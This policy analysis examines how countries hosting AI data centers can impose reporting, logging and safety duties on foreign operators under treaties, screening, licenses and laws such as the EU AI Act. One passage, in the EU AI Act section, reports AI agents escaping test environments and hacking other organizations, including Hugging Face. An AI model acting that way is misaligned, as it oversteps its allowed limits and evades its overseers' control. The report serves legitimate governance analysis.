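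The case is only weeks old, but a country of five and a half million people has made one of the world's largest companies stop work on its biggest investment in Europe, and the company has not publicly threatened to leave.

### After the money is spent

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, explained in 1971 why a host country's power grows after a company invests. Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among countries, so the host offers low taxes and light rules. Once the mine is open, the company cannot move it, so the host can raise taxes or demand a share of ownership, and the company will accept a lot before it abandons the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Companies know the pattern, so they ask for guarantees in advance or invest only if they can recover their money quickly.

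Later research found that the theory fits some industries better than others. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries found that host governments did bargain with foreign companies but did not steadily gain power over them the way they did in mining. A manufacturer keeps bringing new technology that the host wants, so the host has a reason to keep treating it well.

A data center's building, cooling and grid connection stay where they are, like a mine. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the capital cost, and companies replace this equipment every three to six years. Of the $37.9 billion projected for Stargate UAE, about $30 billion would go to computing equipment and less than $8 billion to everything else.

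If the equipment lasts four years, the company has about $30 billion at stake when the site opens, about $15 billion after two years, and almost nothing after four. The company then has to decide where to spend the next $30 billion. The host's bargaining power is greatest soon after a delivery of chips and falls as they wear out. It stays above its level before construction, because the company still has a working grid connection that could take years to replace.

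Expansion carries a similar risk, because companies often build large sites in stages and may never build the second if the host imposes harsh terms after the first. This protects the investor from sudden demands, but it also limits how far a government can tighten safety duties as AI models become more dangerous. Malaysia, which always wanted the next project, relaxed its ownership rule whenever investment weakened.

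A host has less leverage over the tenant than over the operator, because an AI developer that rents machines has no building in the country and can leave when its contract ends. The operator's investment makes it easier for the host to demand logs and reports, but it helps little with duties that only the tenant can fulfill. If the host introduces testing rules after the site opens, the developer can move its next training run abroad, leaving the operator to find another customer for machines it has already paid for. An operator that foresees this will resist testing rules on its tenants' behalf.

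Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosts could also become powerful by holding a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. They compare a country or group in that position to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and argue that even a single-digit share could do real damage if its owners could credibly take it offline. But a government that switched off a data center to enforce a logging duty would cut off its own users and warn other investors, so the threat is more plausible in a diplomatic crisis than in a dispute over records.

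### Pressure from the home country

President Trump also criticized Google's Finnish plan on September 14, five days after Google announced it. According to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), he wrote that he was not happy with the plan, said Google had found American permits too difficult to obtain, and urged the company to change its mind. The Finnish newspaper Kaleva's *Trump* (2026) called his intervention a surprising turn.

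On November 20, Trump went further and threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, saying China would otherwise "take all of them." His only example was a project in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow to proceed (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). But he also said companies "can" build abroad if they pay.

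Nobody knows the rate of Trump's proposed tax, which companies would pay it or when it would begin. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's summary of the briefing repeated his remarks, but that none of its releases that day set out a policy. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) adds that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to do so or use existing powers to penalize companies.

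The effect of such a tax would depend on the company's next best site. A tax of 5 percent of a 100-megawatt site's value would be about $500 million. For a company choosing between Finland and Texas, this would be almost as bad as a one-year delay in Finland, and much training capacity would probably stay in the United States. A company choosing between Finland and Sweden would pay the same tax in either country, so Finland's own conditions would matter as much as before. Capacity that has to be near European users would mostly stay in Europe and cost more.

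A company that waits six months to learn whether a threatened tax is real loses about as much as the Emirates' entire lead over the United States. A host that wants to add a safety duty during those months is dealing with an investor who is already nervous, mainly for a reason the host can't control.

The tax would affect some hosts more than others. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, and the tax would not apply to their sites. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa are among the countries with more than $10 billion in projects that have no identifiable American or Chinese operator. The tax might also not apply to sites that a local company builds and an American one rents, like G42's in Abu Dhabi, unless the law also covered tenants.

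American politics pushes companies to build abroad. According to Bragg, voters chose to limit development in 52 of the 53 local and state ballot measures on data centers in 2026. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, expects technology companies to look for more accommodating governments in Latin America. Trump has urged American communities to welcome data centers and make the companies pay them. If communities refuse anyway, foreign hosts gain bargaining power, because a company that cannot build in Virginia has one fewer alternative to Chile.

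Some analysts argue that the United States needs data centers abroad. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) proposes global partnerships. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing five months before Trump's threat, argue in more detail that American power supply may not keep up, that some customers and privacy laws require local computing, and that companies can spread the political burden by building in several allied countries. They also warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf, where Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain.

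The proposed coalition of democracies would share standards for transparency and incident reporting, among other things. A host's safety duties could then help it win American approval for a site. A flat tax would not reward the host this way, because a company would pay the same whether its data center reported every large training run or nothing.

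## What trade and investment treaties allow

Even if an operator would accept requirements to provide reports and logs, the host country may have promised other governments not to impose some of these requirements. Most countries that want data centers belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and have signed investment treaties, and several have recently negotiated with the United States over tariffs. Negotiators wrote most of the rules with factories, oil fields and ordinary software in mind, so lawyers have to work out how the rules apply to records of computing.

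### Banned, restricted and unrestricted requirements

UNCTAD sorts performance requirements into three classes. The WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures (TRIMs), in force since 1995, bans the first class: local content requirements, requirements to balance imports with exports, and certain limits on a company's exports or its access to foreign currency. Some bilateral and regional treaties restrict a second, longer list, including requirements to form joint ventures, hire locally, meet export targets, conduct research or transfer technology. Governments can impose requirements in the third class, which covers everything else.

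The WTO ban grew out of a dispute over Canada's undertakings. Foreign investors who needed approval under the 1974 screening law often promised to buy Canadian goods. The United States complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, and in February 1984 its members adopted a panel's ruling that these promises broke the rule against favoring domestic products. The panel rejected Canada's argument that investors offered the promises freely, because Canada could enforce them once it had accepted them, and because a deal between a government and an investor could not take away the rights of other countries whose goods lost out.

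The GATT panel on Canada's investment screening allowed promises to export, because no GATT rule stopped a government from seeking them. For that reason, the TRIMs ban leaves out export targets, although many later treaties prohibit them. The United States did not contest Canada's right to screen investors, only the content of some undertakings that investors had given. A term that breaks a treaty would therefore still break it even if the operator signed willingly.

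In their basic form, compute reporting, logging and safety duties fall in UNCTAD's unrestricted class, but other rules can apply depending on a duty's details.

| Term in the host's rules | Class | Rule to check |
|---|---|---|
| Report large clusters and training runs | Unrestricted | Equal treatment of foreign companies |
| Log customers, capacity and times | Unrestricted | Equal treatment of foreign companies |
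| Keep a copy of the logs in the country | Unrestricted | Digital trade rules on data and computer location |
| Use locally made monitoring equipment | Banned by the WTO | TRIMs |
| Hire a local auditor | Not on UNCTAD's list | Treaty bans on preferring local services |
| Employ local people as security staff | Restricted in some treaties | Bans on employment requirements |
| Test a model and report the result | Unrestricted | Depends on how much the report reveals |
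| Give officials the model or its code | Restricted in some treaties | Bans on technology transfer and source-code access |

TRIMs covers only goods, so it applies to the equipment, while the auditor comes under other rules. A host can avoid problems under both by specifying what the records must contain and what qualifications an auditor needs, without requiring the equipment or the auditor to be local.

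### Equal treatment of foreign companies

Under nearly all investment treaties, governments promise national treatment, meaning they will treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones in similar circumstances. IISD points out that imposing requirements only on foreign investors would break this promise. Requiring every large operator to keep logs would avoid the problem.

A rule that doesn't mention nationality can still affect only foreign companies. Suppose a country applies a safety duty to data centers above 100 megawatts. American companies run all four of the sites that large, while domestic companies run thirty smaller ones. An American operator could argue that the government chose the threshold to spare its own companies. The government could defend the threshold well if it was based on risk, for example because only sites of that size can finish a large training run within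 a few months. Its defense would be much weaker if it had set the threshold just above the largest domestic site.

Unequal enforcement can also lead to a dispute. According to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, investors in the American online retailer Coupang have given notice of claims against South Korea under its trade agreement with the United States. They allege that after a data breach, the authorities treated Coupang's Korean subsidiary more harshly than comparable Korean and Chinese companies. A host country would risk a similar complaint if it fined a foreign operator for missing logs but ignored the same gaps at a domestic one.

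The WTO's agreement on services (GATS) adds promises that each country chose sector by sector. Many countries opened computer services, which include data processing. In a sector it has opened without reservations, a government may not limit the number of suppliers, the total volume of service or the share of foreign ownership. A national cap on computing capacity could break that rule, but a duty to report capacity sets no such limit.

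Bans carry more legal risk than reporting requirements. In 2005 the WTO's appeals judges treated an American ban on online gambling as a quota of zero on a service the United States had opened to foreigners. They accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost in part because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A host that prohibited untested training runs might also have to show that its ban was necessary and applied equally to domestic companies. It could meet the second requirement by holding domestic developers to the same rule.

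### Access to code and models

Governments that sign technology transfer bans usually worry that a host will pass a foreign company's knowledge to local rivals. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which applied to the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994 to 2020, barred its members from making investors transfer technology or other proprietary knowledge to a person in the host country, or from enforcing an investor's promise to do so. But it let governments require investors to use a particular technology to meet general health, safety or environmental rules. This exception would help a host that demanded a minimum standard of security against theft.

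Digital trade chapters also restrict officials' access to software. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Malaysia, Singapore, Japan and Australia, bars governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of letting companies sell or use it. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but it lets regulators obtain the code and algorithms for a specific investigation or inspection.

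Capacity logs should cause little trouble under these clauses, since they record who used which machines and when. Safety duties vary in how much they make a tenant disclose. Sending officials a test score discloses much less than describing training methods. If officials want to run the tests themselves, they may need the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, so a clause limited to source code might not protect them, but they are valuable proprietary information.

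In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, McLaughlin (2022) includes algorithmic transparency requirements among the AI rules that can act as barriers to investment. The article argues that existing treaty exceptions are too narrow to cover the concerns behind such rules, and that the outcome of a dispute would be hard to predict.

Treaty rules on data could also affect where the logs are kept. The CPTPP generally prohibits a government from requiring companies to place their computers in its territory, though it allows exceptions for legitimate public policy aims. A data center operator already has computers there, so a duty to keep a local copy of its logs is a small addition. A ban on sending another copy to the operator's head office would be harder to defend, as would a ban on a tenant moving an untested model abroad, although the second ban may be the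 only way to stop the tenant from avoiding a testing duty.

### The American agreements of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 the United States withdrew support for source-code and data-flow rules in WTO talks, partly to leave room for its own regulation. The Trump administration has since put similar rules into bilateral deals called Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. By March 2026 it had signed eight, including deals with Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia and Taiwan, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026).

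The *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, signed on October 26, 2025, bars Malaysia from discriminating against American digital services, though a footnote preserves its right to regulate in the public interest. In an annex, summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*, Malaysia also promises to stop requiring American social media and cloud providers to pay a contribution, and to apply its laws to them transparently and without discrimination. A logging duty that covered all large data center operators would fit these terms.

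The clause on market entry is stricter. Malaysia may not require American companies to hand over or give access to technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business, and it may not enforce a commitment to do so. It also may not require them to use a particular technology, so a duty to install government-approved logging software would be a problem.

An exception lets a regulator obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. Read literally, the exception does not cover model weights, so a Malaysian regulator could have a clearer right to inspect the code that trained a model than the model itself. Malaysia could argue that a request during an investigation is not a condition of doing business, but asking for test results would be safer.

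The agreement also extends to the United States any services commitment that Malaysia has made or later makes to a country outside ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. If Malaysia promised Japan not to restrict some kind of cloud service, the promise would cover American companies too. Malaysia must also consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that threatens essential American interests. This requirement could affect a joint logging pact with other host countries. But Malaysia also agreed to explore screening foreign investment for security risks, including in critical infrastructure.

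The US trade deals with Malaysia and Cambodia appear to be more than political understandings because they have some features of binding treaties, according to Baker Botts lawyers in *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground*. The Malaysian deal takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. In July 2026 the Malaysian trade minister said members of parliament would be consulted before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

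Malaysia is under pressure to honor the deal anyway. On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed extra tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods, and said they could reach 25 percent if Malaysia's commitments under the deal proved unsatisfactory. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to negotiate. The agreement's main text has no tribunal for disputes. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken the agreement, it can act under American law, after consultations where practicable. A Malaysian minister considering a rule that American cloud companies dislike therefore has to think about tariffs on the country's other exports, however lawyers interpret the clause.

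In a joint statement in July 2025, Indonesia also promised certainty about transferring personal data to the United States, which would make it harder to insist that customer records stay in Indonesia. The two countries published the full agreement in February 2026. It takes effect 90 days after they exchange the necessary notices, according to Ringel and Crosswy's *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia* (2026). In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called it a proposed agreement. Thailand and the United States announced on November 17 that they had substantially finished negotiating their agreement, but Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) notes that they have not yet signed it.

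### Conditions tied to an advantage

Treaties often give governments more freedom to set conditions when a company accepts them in return for a benefit. Under Article 1106(4) of NAFTA, a government could give an investor an advantage on condition that the investor located production, provided a service, trained or employed workers, built facilities or carried out research in the country. According to IISD, a 2012 draft of the trans-Pacific agreement had almost the same list. A research condition attached to a tax break, like Brazil's, would fit this list.

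TRIMs has no such exception for local content. It applies to conditions a company must meet "to obtain an advantage" as well as mandatory ones, so a government could not offer a faster grid connection to companies that agree to buy locally made servers.

Reporting and logging requirements do not need the exception where no treaty prohibits them, but it could protect extra terms, such as training local inspectors. The exception has limits, because if permission to operate counted as an advantage, governments could treat every mandatory requirement as a condition of an incentive. A tax break clearly counts as an advantage, and priority for a scarce grid connection probably does, but a basic operating license probably does not.

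Canada lost a NAFTA case over a mandatory condition of this kind. Mobil and Murphy Oil had invested in two oil fields off Newfoundland, where operators had to support research in the province. In 2004 the regulator issued guidelines that set a minimum for this spending, based on the companies' revenues. The fields were already producing oil, and the companies needed the regulator's authorization to continue. They brought the NAFTA claim after losing in the Canadian courts.

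In 2012 the tribunal found that research and training were services, and that the guidelines violated NAFTA by making the companies buy them locally. One of the three arbitrators dissented because he thought Canada had reserved the right to impose such rules when it signed the treaty. The tribunal later awarded Mobil C$13.9 million and Murphy C$3.4 million. In 2020 Canada settled a second claim by Mobil, which covered later years.

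The companies also claimed that the change in the rules was unfair. All three arbitrators rejected that argument because, in their view, NAFTA's minimum standard of treatment did not guarantee that regulation would stay the same. Canada lost because it had told the companies where to spend money. A host country that required an existing data center to keep logs would have a stronger case than Canada did, provided it let the operator choose its suppliers.

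### Exceptions for security and public policy

If a duty breaks a treaty rule, the host may be able to rely on an exception. GATS allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to enforce laws on matters such as privacy and safety, as long as the government does not use them to discriminate unfairly. These exceptions suit a testing duty fairly well, but many older investment treaties have no comparable exceptions.

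Security exceptions are usually narrow. The WTO's exception covers a country's own essential security interests in limited circumstances, such as war or an emergency in international relations. It would be a poor basis for a peacetime rule against AI accidents, especially one that mainly protects people in other countries.

Tribunals have also disagreed about how far to trust a government that cites security. On the government's orders, an Indian state company canceled a lease of satellite capacity to the company Devas, and two groups of investors brought separate claims. White & Case reports that the tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case rejected India's security defense. The tribunal in the other case attributed 60 percent of the cancellation to security and reduced the damages. A third tribunal deferred to Canada's decision to stop the investor Global Telecom from converting its shares in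 a phone company into voting shares.

Those disputes concerned a canceled contract and a refusal to let an investor take control, both much harsher than a duty to keep records. Huawei's claim against Sweden, over its exclusion from the country's 5G network, should add to this small body of rulings. A host that wants to use the security defense would do well to write down its reasons when it adopts a duty, since a tribunal may later ask how much of the measure those reasons explain.

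### Duties added after construction

Companies worry most about rules that change after they invest. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which represents investors, argues in *AI Data Center Buildout* that data centers are unusually exposed to such changes and advises companies to plan their treaty protection before committing money. At least 2,608 investment agreements were in force at the end of 2023, and many let a foreign investor bring a claim before an international tribunal.

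Investors most often claim a breach of "fair and equitable treatment," a standard they use to challenge arbitrary decisions and broken assurances. Spain, for example, promised solar producers from 2007 a fixed price for the working life of their plants, and attracted an estimated €13 billion of foreign investment. After the financial crisis it replaced the scheme with lower, regulated returns that also applied to existing plants. Investors brought more than fifty claims and have won a substantial majority of those decided so far.

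According to Quinn Emanuel, investors who could point to a decree on a named facility or a specific government promise did better than those who had relied only on general legislation. In an early case brought by the company Charanne, the tribunal found no specific commitment and ruled for Spain. The pattern is less clear in Italy's cases. Italy had signed twenty-year contracts with individual solar producers and then cut their guaranteed payments by 17 to 25 percent, yet tribunals have split on whether it broke its treaty obligations.

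A host would reply that no investor can expect the law to stay the same, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. Uruguay won on this ground in 2016, when a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's challenge to its cigarette packaging rules and held that manufacturers of a harmful product should expect stricter regulation. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represents investors, accepts that treaties do not freeze a country's laws, and that even-handed, proportionate rules are much safer than retroactive or discriminatory ones.

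The size of the burden also favors the host. Italy cut the income of existing plants by about a fifth, whereas the $5 million-a-year compliance program in the earlier example would cost 0.6 percent of a 100-megawatt site's value. Tribunals usually award money rather than order a government to repeal a rule, so a claim for only the cost of paperwork would probably not be worth the legal fees. An operator that blamed the duty for losing a big tenant could claim far more, but it would have to prove that the tenant left because of the logs.

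Poor procedure can lose a case that the host would otherwise win. In 2011 the Canadian province of Ontario paused offshore wind projects, citing scientific uncertainty, although the American company Windstream already had a contract to sell the province power. The tribunal that heard Windstream's claim found that the government had done little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the company in legal and contractual limbo. It awarded Windstream C$25.2 million. A host that suspended a data center's expansion for years while deciding what must be logged would risk a similar result.

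Ireland changed its policy more safely. In December 2025 its regulator effectively ended the pause on new grid connections around Dublin and set strict conditions on backup power and renewable energy. These apply to new data centers, so companies know about them before they build. AI safety duties can't always work this way, because dangerous models may arrive long after the building opens. A government can still give operators time to adjust and state in its original approval that safety rules may change.

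A host country also has to be careful about what else it promises. India's tax holiday for cloud companies runs until 2047. If India began to require logs as a condition of each year's relief, companies could argue that they had relied on an unconditional offer when they invested. India could answer that it made the offer in general legislation, which gave no individual company an assurance. Saudi Arabia would find it harder to answer a complaint if it adopted its draft hub law, agreed that a particular site would operate under foreign law, and later imposed its own logging duty there.

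## Where to attach the obligation: screening, incentives, permits or general law

Treaties leave a host country a good deal of room to require reports, logs and safety tests, but its government still has to choose how to impose them. It could write a logging duty into an undertaking during investment screening, make it a condition of a tax break or a faster grid connection, attach it to a license that every large data center needs, or pass a general law on cloud services or AI models. The logs would be much the same in each case, but the choice determines which companies have to keep them and whether the government can tighten the rules later.

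### Four instruments for one duty

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Changing it later | Who enforces it | How an investor avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening undertaking | The investor that signed it | Usually needs the investor's consent | Screening authority, sometimes through a court | Builds a new site, takes a small stake or rents from a local owner |
| Condition on a tax break or grid connection | Companies that accept the benefit | Possible each year for a tax break, hard once a site has its power | Tax authority or energy regulator | Turns down the benefit |
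| Operating license | Every operator above a certain size | Regulator amends the terms after giving notice | Licensing regulator | Stays below the threshold or builds abroad |
| General law on cloud services or AI models | Anyone who offers the service or model in the country | Legislature or regulator amends the rules | AI or telecom regulator | Leaves the market or keeps the model for internal use |

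The companies that accept conditions in return for a benefit may not be the ones a government most wants to watch. By the earlier figures, American state tax incentives are worth $338 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site, compliance costs $60 million, and each 1 percent of lost revenue costs about $170 million. An operator that would lose more than about 1.6 percent of its revenue by logging its customers would therefore be better off giving up the tax break. The government would get careful records of customers such as banks and universities, while customers who insisted on secrecy would rent from other operators.

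No large operator can decline a license. A company needs an operating license for as long as it runs the site, but a building permit only once, so the regulator can change the license terms as chips and models change. Other industries already work this way. Airlines have to keep security plans and passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding, as Heim and colleagues point out, and some governments make telecom companies keep records of customers' activity for a set period. Heim and colleagues would hold AI companies that run their own data centers to the same rules as cloud companies, so that no company could avoid the rules by calling its computing internal.

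Most countries would need a new law and a regulator to license operators, perhaps to oversee two or three sites. If officials took three months to grant a license, the delay would also cost a large operator more than the reporting itself. The government could avoid that delay by letting operators register, start work at once and face checks afterward.

A general law can apply to machines in other countries. A law on cloud services could cover any operator that sells to local customers, wherever its servers are. A law on AI models binds the developer directly, so the host country doesn't have to rely on the operator to pass on the duties by contract.

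### The EU's AI Act follows the customer

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A developer that moves its training from Ireland to Malaysia keeps the same duties as long as it sells to Europeans. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact and hold responsible.

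Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can change the threshold for this group, 10²⁵ operations, without a new law.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million under California's law.

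The AI Office began by requesting information about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received requests. That summer, AI agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient.

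*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any EU-based organizations. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defense, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the law covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

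The text supports each side in part. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, which helps the Commission. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside a laboratory, not an agent's escape from one. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company had already released the model when the incident happened. The law may not apply at all to a model that a company never sells.

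A host country might fill this gap with a license. Training and testing happen inside a building, so a regulator could require any large site to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, whether the developer plans to sell the model or keep it to itself. The developer could still avoid the rule by testing in another country.

Researchers disagree about how far the European duties spread beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues summarize both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell one model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only to European customers, because the paperwork costs little compared with the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both can be right about different duties. A developer that tests and secures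 a model for Europe has done so for everyone, but a government elsewhere will not see the incident reports unless it asks for them.

The approach also depends on market size. A developer that earns $10 million a year in a country will probably block local users if the country's testing law costs it $20 million a year. According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for model providers in the sample, so they could face this problem. They could reduce it by accepting the documents that developers already prepare for the EU.

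Political pressure may limit enforcement even in a large market. Leicht thinks enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile and notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the law. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases will be the first real test of such enforcement.

### The American accord

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

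*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports.

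Trump called the accord "morally binding," and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation. The accord contains no penalties or deadlines, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

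In December the companies promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

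The accord's clear advantage is speed. The idea came out of a state dinner the week before the signing, while the EU took more than five years to go from its first proposal to enforcement. The commitments also apply wherever a company operates, so a signatory that trains a model in Abu Dhabi has made the same promises as one that trains in Texas.

Host countries would get little from the accord, however. The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord does not give foreign governments a copy of their report. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). They are two of the world's largest cloud companies and hold the records of capacity and customers that a host would most want. A host could still use the accord by requiring large tenants to show the auditor's conclusions before they start a training run. The audit would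 then have consequences in that country, even though it remains voluntary in the United States.

### The argument over screening

Officials have the most leverage before construction, when the company still needs their approval. This is a good argument for setting terms early, but it doesn't favor investment screening in particular, because screening offices rarely review new sites, while every new data center needs planning permission and electricity.

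Screening offices also have staff who know how to negotiate security terms, demand documents and inspect a site. A new AI regulator would take years to gain that experience. Many governments have already given AI work to older institutions, and four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Screening staff, however, mostly know about ownership and espionage, and few could tell whether a reported training run was plausible. Schwab and colleagues found that, by contrast, almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI models have the power to act on what they find. A government could let the evaluators check the reports and leave the inspections and orders to the screening office.

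The third attraction is confidentiality, but it also keeps other governments and the public from judging the terms or their enforcement, as it does with CFIUS agreements. American officials face a similar complaint about their voluntary reviews of advanced models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates urged President Trump to publish the framework for those reviews. A screening authority could meet most of this objection by publishing its standard terms and keeping only the details of each site secret.

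Critics object that screening mostly covers foreign companies. It would not cover G42, the local owner in Abu Dhabi. Britain and the Netherlands also screen domestic buyers, but only when a company changes hands. A license required of everyone covers more sites and avoids most complaints of discrimination under investment treaties.

Investors dislike case-by-case bargaining because they cannot predict the terms. Officials can answer that sites differ, and that a cluster for military customers needs stricter rules than one that renders films. Officials could address both concerns by publishing standard terms and adding to them only for a stated reason.

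The most serious objection is that ministers can easily trade the duty away. The government that reviews the investment usually wants it badly, and if officials drop a logging clause in the last week of confidential talks, nobody outside them will find out. Ministers can weaken a license too, but they have to change a published rule to do so, and the operators that already comply will ask why a newcomer got better terms.

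Screening is still the natural place for terms about foreign control, such as a promise to keep a copy of the logs in the host country or to announce any change of ownership. A license can cover everything that applies equally to domestic operators.

### When one country gains by dropping the duty

Whichever instrument a host country uses to impose a safety duty, another country can offer the company a site without it. Suppose a company will build one data center in either country A or country B, which are equally attractive. The data center is worth $100 million to its host in taxes, wages and fees. The duty prevents harm that each country values at $20 million, wherever the data center is built, because a stolen model or a cyberattack can hurt people in both.

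If both countries have the duty, or neither does, each has an even chance of getting the site. If only one has it, we assume the site goes to the other. The table shows what each country can expect, in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps the duty | B drops the duty |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the duty** | A 70, B 70 | A 0, B 100 |
| **A drops the duty** | A 100, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |

Country A gains $30 million by dropping the duty if B keeps it, and $50 million if B drops it too. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries drop the duty and end up with $50 million each, when they could have had $70 million each by keeping it.

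The result would be different if each country valued the protection at more than $50 million, because neither would then gain by abandoning a duty that the other kept. Each would still be reluctant to adopt the duty first, since a country that acted alone would lose both the site and the protection.

The table also assumes that any duty sends the site to the neighboring country, which is unlikely for a duty that costs the operator 0.6 percent of the site's value. Suppose that being the only one with the duty cuts a country's chance of winning the site from 50 to 40 percent. If B keeps the duty and A drops it, A's expected income rises by $10 million. But the site is now subject to the duty only if B wins it, so A's expected protection falls from $20 million to $8 million, and A loses $2 million overall. With these values, a country gains by dropping the duty while its neighbor keeps it only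 if this raises its chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the shift is less than about 8 points, a country gains by imposing the duty even if its neighbor never does.

A shared threshold prevents this shift. If A requires reports on clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second and B only on those above 10²⁰, the operator of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips must report in A but not in B. If both use 10¹⁹, the operator gains nothing by moving to B.

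A could sign the agreement and then stop asking for reports, gaining up to $30 million on one project. If B responded by dropping the duty too, A would expect $50 million instead of $70 million from each later project, and two more projects would wipe out the gain. So the agreement is more stable between countries that expect to compete for several big data centers, rather than just one, and can see each other's reports.

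A few host countries with spare electricity could be enough to make the obligation effective, even if other countries don't adopt it. Abungu and colleagues open their paper with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that a single weak link anywhere could start a regulatory race to the bottom. That fear is reasonable for AI models, which anyone can copy in minutes, but less convincing for data centers, which need power and chips. If companies want to build 5 gigawatts in the next three years and countries outside the agreement can power only 500 megawatts, companies must accept the duty for the other nine-tenths or wait.

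The United States would be the most important country outside such an agreement. It has no general federal duty to report clusters, so American companies could avoid the hosts' rules by building at home, at least where they can get power.

The United States could also make an agreement among hosts almost unnecessary. If it required buyers to report their clusters as a condition of every export license for advanced chips, no host that depends on those chips would lose a site by asking for the same report. This would not work where operators can get Chinese chips instead, and the reports would go only to Washington unless it agreed with the host government to share them.

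According to UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, G42 is improving its controlled environment for sensitive technology in line with security and governance requirements agreed by the UAE and US governments. G42 and its American partners are also exploring a shared system for monitoring that environment. Other host countries could ask for similar access to monitoring when they negotiate over chips.

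### Joint standards so far

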